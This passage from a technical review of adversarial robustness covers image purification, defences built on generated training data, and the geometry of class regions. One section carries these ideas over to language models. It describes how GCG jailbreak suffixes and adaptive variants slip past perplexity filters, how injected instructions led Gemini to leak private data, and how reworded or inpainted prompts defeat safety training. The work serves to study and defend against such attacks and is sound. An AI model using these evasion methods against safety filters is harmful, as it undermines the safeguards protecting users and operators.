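Hoang and colleagues argue that a purifier is effective only if it also resists an attacker who knows the noise. This may be too strict for a deployed system, since a defender can draw new noise for each input and no attacker can predict it. The protection is then legitimate, but it is closer to that of randomised smoothing than to that of projecting the input onto the manifold. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and can certify the result.

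Keeping the purifier itself secret helps much less. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built attacks on one diffusion purifier and tested them on others that the attack had never queried, using the same classifier throughout. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. Switching between purifiers at random would therefore offer little protection, because one perturbation can defeat several of them.

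That result is for untargeted attacks. When the attacker needed a particular wrong answer at the same budget, most of the tested attacks almost never transferred. So a secret purifier may still protect against a targeted attack of this size, as long as the attacker cannot get gradients from it.

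## Applying the same idea to language models

The defences described so far rely on small, continuous changes to pixel values, which are not possible in text. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed list), so an attacker can only add, remove or replace whole tokens.

A small edit to a text can also change its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) compares "This film is good" with "This film is bad", where one changed word reverses the meaning, and with "This film is goodd", where an extra letter leaves it intact. For chatbots, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, see little point in a distance budget, which limits how much an attacker may change the input. Such budgets made sense for images because the altered picture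 was supposed to look unchanged to a person, but people rarely check what reaches a chatbot. Since the attacker can add as much text as the model accepts, they propose limiting the attacker's computation instead.

Attacks on text classifiers are usually untargeted, while attacks on chatbots are more often targeted. A jailbreak is meant to make the model answer a particular request it would normally refuse, and a prompt injection hides instructions in an email or document to make the model take a particular action.

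A defender can look for the manifold of natural text either in the vectors a model computes from text or in the probabilities a language model assigns to it.

### Projecting sentence embeddings

Language models can compute a single embedding for a whole text, and these vectors do vary continuously. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, applied the projection idea behind Defense-GAN to them. Their defence has two training steps and three steps for each new text:

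1. Compute the embedding t = F(x) of every training text x with a language model F.
2. Train a generative adversarial network on these embeddings. Its generator G(z, c) takes a random vector z and a code c that selects one of several clusters.
3. For a new text, compute t and let a second network choose the cluster c.
4. Draw a number of random vectors z and keep the one, z*, whose output G(z, c) lies closest to t.
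5. Give G(z*, c) to the classifier instead of t.

Like Defense-GAN, this is an unsupervised defence.

The code c is there because embeddings of natural texts form separate clusters. As with images, a generator that varies smoothly over one connected set of inputs also produces embeddings in the gaps between clusters, where no natural text lies. When Nguyen and Luu used such a generator with the language model RoBERTa, accuracy on film reviews under one attack fell from 51.6% to 2.9%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by less than 0.2 percentage points, so testing on natural data would not have revealed the problem.

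To test whether adversarial texts leave the manifold, they measured the distance between each review's embedding and its projection onto the manifold. Attacked reviews were clearly further from it than natural ones for all three language models they tried. Reviews with the same share of words replaced by random synonyms were not, so word substitution alone did not cause the difference.

This evidence concerns the embedding of an attacked review, and the text may still read naturally. If an attack stops as soon as the model's answer changes, it could leave the embedding in the gap between the positive and negative clusters.

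The defence raised accuracy under attack considerably. The three attacks in the table replace words with synonyms or with other words that fit the context. They could change up to 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a review.

| Texts and language model | Defence | Unaltered | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, BERT | None | 94.39% | 39.2% | 27.9% | 39.0% |
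| News topics, BERT | Projection | 94.29% | 70.0% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | None | 93.24% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | Projection | 93.26% | 60.5% | 66.8% | 51.6% |
| Film reviews, XLNet | None | 93.59% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Film reviews, XLNet | Projection | 93.62% | 25.3% | 37.9% | 21.3% |

Projection beat three other defences in most comparisons, with almost no loss on unaltered texts. On film reviews with XLNet, however, synonym-based adversarial training did better under two of the three attacks.

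These attacks try replacement words and compare the classifier's scores, which the random draws in step 4 make noisy. None of them follows a gradient through the projection. Defense-GAN also looked strong until attackers searched its generator's range directly, so the gains here are best read as upper bounds. Drawing more candidates in step 4 slightly reduced robustness, much as longer searches had for Defense-GAN. Nguyen and Luu suggest that a larger search finds improbable vectors that match the attacked embedding closely but do not lie on the true manifold.

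### Filtering prompts by perplexity

A language model already contains a prior on natural text, because it assigns a probability to each token given those before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text x of t tokens:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40, their product is 1/8,000 and the perplexity is the cube root of 8,000, or 20. The perplexity would be the same if each token had been one of 20 equally likely options. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

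This works well against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a jailbreak attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds a string of placeholder tokens to a harmful request, then repeatedly swaps them, guided by the model's gradients, to make the model more likely to comply. The search doesn't reward fluency, so the added string usually ends up as gibberish.

Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 20 and the attacker appends a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 50,000. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of √(20 × 50,000), or 1,000. If the request had 60 tokens instead, the same suffix would raise the prompt's perplexity to only about 141. A windowed filter prevents this dilution by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately and using the highest perplexity.

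*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) measured the perplexity of GCG prompts using GPT-2, a small language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, but so did some ordinary prompts, especially short ones and those with code, mathematics or languages other than English. A typo can also raise perplexity more than reversing a sentence's meaning does. GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, compared with 1,045 for "This film is goodd" and 237 for "This film is bad".

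Since suffix attacks are long and many of the false alarms were short, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It detected 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

Jain and colleagues found that plain and windowed filters stopped essentially all GCG prompts. The plain filter also rejected an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter 8.9%. They considered these rates too high for a filter that simply discards prompts.

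Jain and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack that included perplexity in GCG's objective. When they weighted perplexity as heavily as the attack could tolerate, its prompts almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the jailbreak success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share of prompts passing a ten-token windowed filter from 17% to 32%. They concluded that adaptive attacks are harder on text than on images because searching over tokens takes so much computation. GCG already needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than a typical attack on images.

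*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* later refined the filter by looking for individual suspicious tokens instead of scoring the whole prompt. But attackers who can start from fluent text do not have to make gibberish more fluent.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this kind of filter on Gemini models. The injected text tried to make the model send a user's private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. They set the filter to flag 1% of harmless content, a false-alarm rate they considered high. One of their attacks produced random-looking tokens, and a filter with a 20-token window detected about 90% of these. Two others produced natural-language instructions with no clear spikes in perplexity. Against Gemini 2.0 with the filter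 in place, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

For *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, using devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. They tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds on six open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). The filter flagged none of the resulting 3,000 records, including 346 successful jailbreaks. All the records come from the same 100 prompts, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Still, the filter missed every prompt even though nobody had designed them to evade it. Their perplexity was at or below that of ordinary prompts, so no threshold could have separated the two groups.

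Perplexity may be more useful for defining which attacks to test. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), filters in effect require attackers to keep perplexity low, much as the norm budget limits attacks on images. Because perplexity scores from different language models are not comparable, the paper proposes a simpler measure based on N-grams, which are short sequences of tokens.

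### Latent adversarial training

A defender can also train the model itself to withstand strange inputs. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) starts from the observation that the space of possible inputs is larger than the manifold of features that matter for a task. Developers cannot search every possible text for failures, but the model's hidden layers represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form, so a failure that is hard to trigger with text may be easier to trigger in those layers.

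Latent adversarial training therefore perturbs a hidden layer. If f is the part of the model before that layer and g the part after it, training solves

min over θ  Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε  loss(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

where θ stands for the model's weights. For each example, the inner step finds the hidden perturbation δ that does the most damage, and the outer step trains the model to give the right answer anyway. Hidden values are continuous, so gradients work and nobody has to search over tokens.

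The method makes only loose use of the manifold. Many perturbed hidden states correspond to no possible input, which Casper and colleagues see as an advantage because it may cover failures that developers have not found. They limit each hidden value to the range seen in the current batch of data to keep perturbations out of irrelevant regions.

They measured the trade-off between performance on unaltered inputs and performance under unfamiliar attacks. On images, latent training improved this trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. On a text classifier, its advantage over adversarial training on embeddings was only 1.1%. The results also depended on which layer they perturbed, and they found no principled way to choose ε.

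This defence creates attack examples throughout training, although they are hidden states rather than texts, so it is not unsupervised. The version for chatbots needs even more supervision. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used prompts that were each paired with a harmful and a harmless answer. Their targeted attack perturbs hidden layers to make the harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to give the harmless one.

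On Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, the GCG attack succeeded 3.9% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 0.9% of the time with added adversarial training. For PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request until it works, the rate fell from 14.3% to 3.3%. The added training perturbed token embeddings as well as hidden layers, so latent training may not account for all of the improvement.

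### Attacks that read like ordinary text

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harmful prompt. Model-specific prompts, such as GCG strings, exploit quirks of one model and generally do not transfer to others. Data-specific prompts, such as requests reworded in the past tense, would plausibly precede a harmful answer in natural text, so they tend to work on many models.

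To find data-specific prompts, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They gave it a harmful answer and used this ability, called inpainting, to generate prompts that might have led to that answer. In their own defence, distributional adversarial training, they kept the 16 most effective of 1,000 such prompts for each harmful behaviour and trained the model being defended to refuse them while an attack perturbed the token embeddings.

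The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. "Any attack" also includes repeated direct requests and an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt. The last column is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
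| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Inpainted prompts only | 20% | 13% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Latent training gave good protection against optimised strings but almost none against inpainted prompts. Training on inpainted prompts alone had nearly the opposite effect, and the random-variation attack still succeeded 88% of the time. Combining the two did best overall, although the inpainting score overstates the protection because the model was trained on prompts from the same method. The combination also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

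For language models, a prior over natural text is useful as a source of realistic attacks to train on, but the harmful answers and the refusals still have to come from supervision.

Purification has no such help. Jain and colleagues describe paraphrasing a prompt as the natural counterpart of purifying an image, but Shi and colleagues found paraphrasing only marginally effective against prompt injections. Pratap and colleagues tested a closer counterpart of diffusion purification, which masks 30% of the tokens, asks the model to fill them in, and takes a majority vote over seven versions. The jailbreak success rate fell from 56% to 28% on one vulnerable model but rose from 24% to 36% on another, though the rise could be due to chance. Average attack success was slightly higher with a defence that paraphrased or summarised prompts (16.0%) than without it (13.3%).

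A GCG attack depends on an unnatural string, so detecting or disrupting that string can stop the attack. A harmful request in ordinary prose is more like an on-manifold adversarial image, and a faithful restoration will preserve the request. A model of natural text can identify improbable prompts, but deciding which probable ones to refuse requires information about harm that the text's probability does not provide.

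## Adding supervision on natural data instead

A class label gives a network little information about a picture. The label "dog" omits the animal's outline, its pose and its resemblance to a wolf, and a network can learn to predict the label from any cue that happens to separate dogs from cats in the training set. Some researchers therefore see adversarial examples as a sign that models have learned too little about natural inputs. They propose training on more information, such as brain recordings, captions or additional pictures, instead of making an assumption about the space around natural data.

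### Why natural data leave the normal directions free

The obvious difficulty is that supervision on natural data applies only on the data manifold. By the theorem of Anders and colleagues, adding a function that is zero on the manifold can change a model's normal gradients without changing any natural output. The exact statement, as Mackey and colleagues give it in *How to track your tangent space*, covers a model with any number m of outputs. For each output i, choose a field Vᵢ that assigns a normal vector to every point of the manifold M. Each field has to be conservative, meaning that it is the gradient of some function. Then there is a smooth function r such that, for every x on M,

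rᵢ(x) = 0  and  ∇⊥rᵢ(x) = Vᵢ(x)

where ∇⊥ is the normal part of the gradient.

In the earlier example, with natural data in the plane x₃ = 0, we can build such a function by taking any smooth function v and setting r(x) = v(x₁, x₂) · x₃. On the plane, r is zero and its gradient is (0, 0, v(x₁, x₂)). The term 10x₃ is the case where v equals 10 everywhere, but v could also be 10 at one image and −500 at another.

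The argument also applies to richer targets, because m can be any number. Suppose a classifier has the form g(h(x)), where h computes hidden features, and a defender has trained those features to match the responses of 8,000 neurons. Replacing h with h + r leaves all 8,000 features unchanged on every natural image. The classifier is as accurate as before and matches the recordings equally well, but its normal gradient may be completely different. Even an unlimited supply of natural images would not help, because r is zero on all of them.

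The theorem guarantees only that such a function exists, and in practice training also constrains the normal gradients. Mackey and colleagues found signs of this with the J-lens, a tool that translates a language model's hidden states into words. It does this using the average derivative of the model's last layer with respect to a hidden layer. When they kept only the tangent part of the derivatives, the translations became much worse, so the normal part was far from arbitrary. The evidence comes from hidden states in three language models, so it bears only indirectly on images.

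### How a richer target can change the features

Natural images also vary slightly in most directions, and richer targets can use this variation. Suppose two cues predict the class of a picture. One is the outline, x₁, which is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The other is a faint texture, x₂, which is close to 0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats. A network with the score x₁ + 40x₂ gives the dog at (1, 0.05) a score of 3. An attacker who lowers x₂ by just 0.1 brings the score down to −1, and the network classifies the picture as a cat.

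Labels alone don't discourage this, but we can add a target that depends only on the outline, such as the response of an animal that ignores the texture. Two dogs at (1, 0.05) and (1, 0.04) have the same label and the same target, but their scores are 3 and 2.6. Training on the extra target penalises that difference and so reduces the weight on x₂. Once that weight is zero, the attacker has to change x₁ by more than 1. Training would still not constrain the weight on a third coordinate that is zero in every natural image.

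The example resembles a theory by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which Salvatore and colleagues discuss. In this theory, models rely on "non-robust features", signals that predict the class well but that people cannot perceive. If the theory is right, a target taken from human or animal vision could steer a network away from these features.

How strongly richer targets penalize a large weight on x₂ depends on how much x₂ varies among natural images. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.01 among dogs, a weight of 40 adds about 0.16 to the average squared error. With a standard deviation of 0.001, it adds only 0.0016, which a little noise in the target could easily hide. Richer targets should therefore work best in directions where natural images vary noticeably, but attackers can still use all the other directions.

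### Training on brain recordings

The best-known attempt to supply such targets is by Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*. They took four steps:

1. They showed natural images to mice and recorded the responses of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex.
2. They trained a model to predict these responses, and used its predictions in place of the recordings, which vary a great deal from one viewing to the next.
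3. For millions of pairs of images, they calculated how similar the predicted responses were.
4. They trained an image classifier with a penalty for hidden features whose similarities differed from those in the mouse brain.

If Sᵢⱼ(l) is the similarity between images i and j in layer l of the classifier, the penalty pushes a weighted sum over layers, Σ γₗ Sᵢⱼ(l), toward the similarity between the brain's responses to the same two images. The penalty uses only unaltered images. Li and colleagues report that the classifier did as well as an ordinary one on standard tests, much better on noisy images, and somewhat better under adversarial attack.

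Mineault and colleagues collected this and three similar results in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. In their table, V1 is the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input, and IT is the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage that responds to whole objects. The gains are in percentage points over a network trained without brain data.

| Brain data | Use in training | Test | Gain |
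|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 mouse V1 neurons, 5,100 images | Match similarities between images | CIFAR-10, random noise | 22.5 |
| Same | Same | CIFAR-100, random noise | 12.9 |
| 188 macaque IT neurons, 2,880 images | Match the geometry of the responses | Same kind of images, L-infinity 0.001 | 20.9 |
| Same | Same | New kind of images, L-infinity 0.002 | 11.1 |
| 102 macaque V1 neurons, 450 textures and noise patterns | Build a first stage that imitates V1 | ImageNet, strong gradient attack | 18.1–37.1 |
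| 458 macaque V1 neurons, 24,075 images | Predict the responses as a second task | Small ImageNet pictures, random corruptions | 9.0 |

The tests behind these seemingly large gains were mild. The table lists random noise and corruptions for the first and last studies, and these are far easier to withstand than an attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the L-infinity budget of 0.001 is about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255, and a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use. The V1-like first stage was tested on a harder attack, but it is a prior built into the network and supplies no extra training targets.

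The baseline also makes the results look better. Mineault and colleagues point out that most of these studies compare brain-trained networks with ordinary ones, whose robust accuracy is close to zero, rather than with adversarially trained ones. An earlier review of the field, in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), called some of the gains quite modest and found no clear answer on whether imitating the brain could make networks significantly more robust on complex natural images.

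It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the brain data. Similarities computed from pixels worked about as well as the mouse ones, likely because the two are closely related. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* reports a correlation of 0.83 between them, so a linear fit using the pixel similarities would account for about 69% of the variance in the mouse ones. This is plausible for V1, whose neurons respond to simple features such as oriented bars. Later visual areas might add more beyond the pixels, but their neurons are harder to model.

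*Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness*, by Bansal and Kancharla, uses a computational model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, instead of recordings. One penalty term aligns the classifier's input gradients with the structures that this model emphasises, and a second keeps the output stable under noise. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 35% under ten steps of projected gradient descent and 23% under AutoAttack. This is a real improvement on zero, and AutoAttack results are rare for this kind of method. However, Jin and Rinard had already reached 36.90% with a penalty that used no knowledge of the brain, although they used a different network and lost a lot of ordinary accuracy.

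### A robust network in place of the brain

Experiments with brain data combine two questions: whether the brain has anything useful for a network to learn, and whether the network can learn it from responses to natural images alone. Mineault and colleagues isolated the second question with a simulation in which an adversarially trained network stood in for the brain. They used MNIST-1D, a collection of short artificial signals that a program can generate in any quantity.

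One group of student networks learned only the teacher's labels. Another also had to reproduce, at each of three hidden layers, the teacher's pattern of similarities between inputs. All of these inputs were unaltered, so the second group received richer supervision but no attack examples. The researchers also trained students adversarially for comparison. With the smallest training set and an L-infinity budget of 0.16, accuracy under attack was as follows:

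| Training of the student | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and matching similarities | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching similarities closed about three-quarters of the gap between ordinary and adversarial training. This is the best evidence that targets on natural data can affect behaviour off the manifold. Under the theorem, a student could copy every similarity perfectly and still be fragile, but these students weren't fragile. However, the conditions were favourable, because the teacher was known to be robust, its layers corresponded to the student's, and its responses contained no noise.

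Brains have none of these advantages. When Mineault and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared as they added noise to the teacher's responses. They suggest cleaning up brain data with predictive models, as Li and colleagues did. Such models improve slowly, because their accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain requires several times as many recordings. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging.

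Adding the similarity penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy by at most one point. Mineault and colleagues say a defender could get the same gain by roughly doubling the computation spent on adversarial training. They see only a narrow direct path from brain data to robust networks, and recommend recording brain responses to adversarial images as well as clean ones. Those recordings would provide a different kind of supervision, because the targets would lie off the data manifold.

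### Unlabelled and generated images in adversarial training

More natural data helps much more when a defender combines it with attack examples. A common form of adversarial training, TRADES, minimises

loss(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. Only the first term uses the label y. The second asks the model to give the same answer throughout a small region around x, and a defender can compute it for any image, labelled or not.

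Two 2019 papers applied this idea to CIFAR-10 by using a classifier to guess labels for unlabelled images, then including those images in adversarial training. On RobustBench, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* has 56.03%. The original TRADES network, which was slightly larger but trained without extra images, scored 53.08%.

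A theoretical result explains why extra images are so useful here. According to Salvatore and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that, for data from a simple Gaussian model, the number of examples needed for robust classification grows at least as fast as the square root of the input dimension. Ordinary classification needs far fewer examples, so a network can have enough data to be accurate but not enough to be robust.

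Generated images later replaced collected ones. A diffusion model can produce millions of new images after training on the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. RobustBench does not count these as extra data because the model learned from the original set. The scores below are all for WideResNet-70-16 networks, but the training methods differ in more than the images they use.

| Added training images | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
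|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Extra real images (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The last row is from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, by Wang, Pang and colleagues. They used half as many generated images as the best 2021 entry and still gained more than four points, so image quality matters as well as the number of images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports that realistic images make adversarial training more efficient, while poor ones limit the gains from further scaling.

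In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer with different shares of real and generated images. This type of network divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. The researchers tested the model with 40 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255.

| Share of generated images | Unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
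|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

A classifier trained without any real photographs did almost as well as the best mixture, and nearly 17 points better than one trained on real photographs alone. The generator learned from those same photographs, so nearly all the benefit must come from its prior on natural images.

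Robust accuracy was about 40% when a diffusion model was used for purification, but it exceeds 70% when the same kind of model supplies images for adversarial training. A purifier has to respond correctly to attacked images that it may never have encountered, and the attacker can search for its errors. A generator that supplies training data only has to produce realistic images, and the classifier then learns from attack examples how to classify inputs near those images.

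The defence is supervised, because its training uses attack examples. The generated images add points along the manifold and the perturbations add labelled points around them, so the method also supervises parts of the space that contain no natural data.

### The highest robust accuracy so far

In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which trained a large network on 300 million generated images. MeanSparse, which modifies that network after training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a BPDA attack.

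Wu and colleagues reported a higher figure that was not on the leaderboard. Their larger vision transformer, trained for 10,000 epochs, was 95.76% accurate on unaltered images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. The transformer has no random step or purifier that would obviously hide its gradients, so this figure is easier to trust than a similar score for a purified model. On CIFAR-100, the same method reached 44.07%, against 42.66% for RobustBench's best entry.

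A hand-built prior can still contribute to adversarial training. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to each image and then applies a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. This raised the robust accuracy of a mid-sized network trained with 20 million generated images from 64.40% to 70.9% under a version of AutoAttack that allows for the noise. Part of this gain comes from a weak baseline, because RobustBench lists 67.31% for an earlier network of the same design trained with the same number of generated images.

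Stalder and colleagues' largest network scored 74.32% under standard AutoAttack and 73.00% under the version that allows for noise. This roughly matched the best result on the leaderboard, with about half the parameters and far less training. They admit that the filter may hide some gradients. They also found that the filter's benefit shrinks as networks grow, perhaps because large adversarially trained networks learn similar filters on their own.

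A perfect score may be impossible at this budget. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes an estimated plateau near 90%, partly because some perturbed images also fool people. The best networks score about 15 points lower, even after training on tens or hundreds of millions of generated images.

### Measuring the region that a network assigns to a class

Accuracy under attack gives little idea of how a network behaves in the rest of the input space. Salvatore and colleagues examined this by asking which images a network would confidently place in a given class. They call the set of such images the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

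{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

This manifold depends on the network and includes any image that the network confidently classifies as a cat, whether or not a person would. Despite its name, it is therefore different from the data manifold.

To draw a sample from this region, they start with an image with random pixel values. They take gradient steps that raise the probability of the class, reset any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1, and stop when the probability exceeds 0.9. Repeating this from many random starts gives a cloud of samples, whose dimension they measure in two ways.

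The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the cloud along its principal directions:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

If the cloud varies equally in n directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is n. For variances of 1, 1 and 0.1, it is 2.1² / 2.01, or about 2.2, so a direction with little variation adds little to the ratio.

The two-nearest-neighbour method measures local dimension instead. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the chance that this ratio is at most μ is 1 − μ^(−d), so the median ratio falls towards 1 as d rises, from 1.26 in three dimensions to 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500. With too few samples, the method underestimates high dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

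Strictly speaking, the region almost always has the full dimension of the input space, because a confidently classified image stays confidently classified after a tiny change. The two measures show how many directions the region is wide in.

| Region | Input dimensions | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images, one CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
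| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Natural images, one ImageNet class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |

To a standard network, "cat" covers images that vary in nearly every direction available. Almost all of them look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples, because a region that extends in nearly all directions will pass close to any image. In a simplified model where the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

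(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where D is the dimension of the input space and R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. Each direction in which the region is flat adds 1/6. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with the full dimension. That supports the trend but does not bring the region within an attacker's reach. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, four times the L2 length of a full 8/255 perturbation.

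Real networks gave stronger evidence. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions that were lower-dimensional and further from both random and natural images. The ImageNet networks also showed both trends.

The sampling method makes the two trends partly dependent. If a short climb from random noise reaches 90% confidence, the resulting sample is still almost random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. A short distance therefore automatically produces a high measured dimension. The correlation also does not show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust, because none of the networks had been trained to reduce it and adversarial training could change both properties separately.

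Partial robustness does not require low-dimensional class regions either. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though the participation ratios of its class regions ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. Recognisable samples appeared only in more robust networks. In one with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the regions for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and some samples from these regions looked like the animals.

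Even in the most robust networks, class regions have about 25 times as many effective dimensions, by participation ratio, as the corresponding natural images. Salvatore and colleagues also compared the main directions of each region with those of natural images and found them only slightly better aligned than chance would predict. Adversarial training had removed most of the surplus dimensions, but those that remained were mostly not the ones natural images use.

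### CLIP and supervision at scale

CLIP is the hardest test of the idea that richer supervision on natural data is enough. Its image encoder and text encoder learned from captioned images to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. A caption carries much more information than one of ten labels, and CLIP learned from far more images than any brain experiment could use.

CLIP does not give class probabilities by itself, so Salvatore and colleagues defined its region for a text as all images whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the text's embedding. This threshold is strict, since photographs matching a general caption such as "an image of a cat" reach only about 0.3, and random noise reaches about 0.25.

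| Text | Input dimensions | Natural images | CLIP's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| "A photo of a truck" | 3,072 | 11 | 2,652 |
| Scenes such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |
| A string of random letters | 150,528 | – | over 135,000 |

The figures are participation ratios. At full resolution, the nearest-neighbour estimates were about 45 for natural images and at least 3,450 for CLIP's regions. Salvatore and colleagues used the random letters as a control and could not distinguish the width of the letters' region from that of the bedroom text's region. A meaningless text should have had a narrower region if the width reflected the variety of real bedrooms. The samples looked like noise in both cases.

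So CLIP matches some noise images to "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as strongly as it matches typical photographs to a general caption. CLIP learned from rich targets on an enormous number of natural images, but it still has the freedom that the theorem describes. The captions determined its response to photographs and left its response to most other images exploitable.

The comparison is limited because, at a threshold of 0.6, the region leaves out most ordinary photographs, so it is not the region CLIP uses when it picks the best of several captions. The comparison also lacks a matching network trained on the same images with plain labels, so the captions may have helped a little. The participation ratio of 2,650 for cats is below the 3,060 of the standard CIFAR-10 network, but the two figures come from different thresholds and designs. Adversarial training, with far simpler targets,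 reduced the ratio to about 250.

The table sets out what each family of defences relies on.

| Family | What it assumes | What it needs | What it leaves unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay and gradient penalties | The output should vary no more than the labels require | Ordinary labels and an extra penalty in training | Responses to larger steps that the gradient does not predict, and mistakes on the manifold |
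| Purification | A model of natural images can replace an attacked image with a natural one of the same class | Unlabelled images and extra computation for every input | The classifier's mistakes on natural-looking images, and the purifier's response to unfamiliar inputs |
| Brain recordings and captions | Features that fit richer targets on natural inputs also behave well nearby | Recordings or captions for many natural inputs | Directions in which natural inputs vary little or not at all |
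| Adversarial training | Small perturbations do not change the correct label | Labels, attack examples and about nine times the computation of ordinary training | Other kinds and sizes of perturbation, and the surroundings of natural inputs unlike the training images |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled or generated images | The same, and the added images are realistic and correctly labelled | The same, plus a large image collection or a good generator | Other kinds and sizes of perturbation, and inputs far from any natural image |

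## Do adversarial examples really leave the data manifold?

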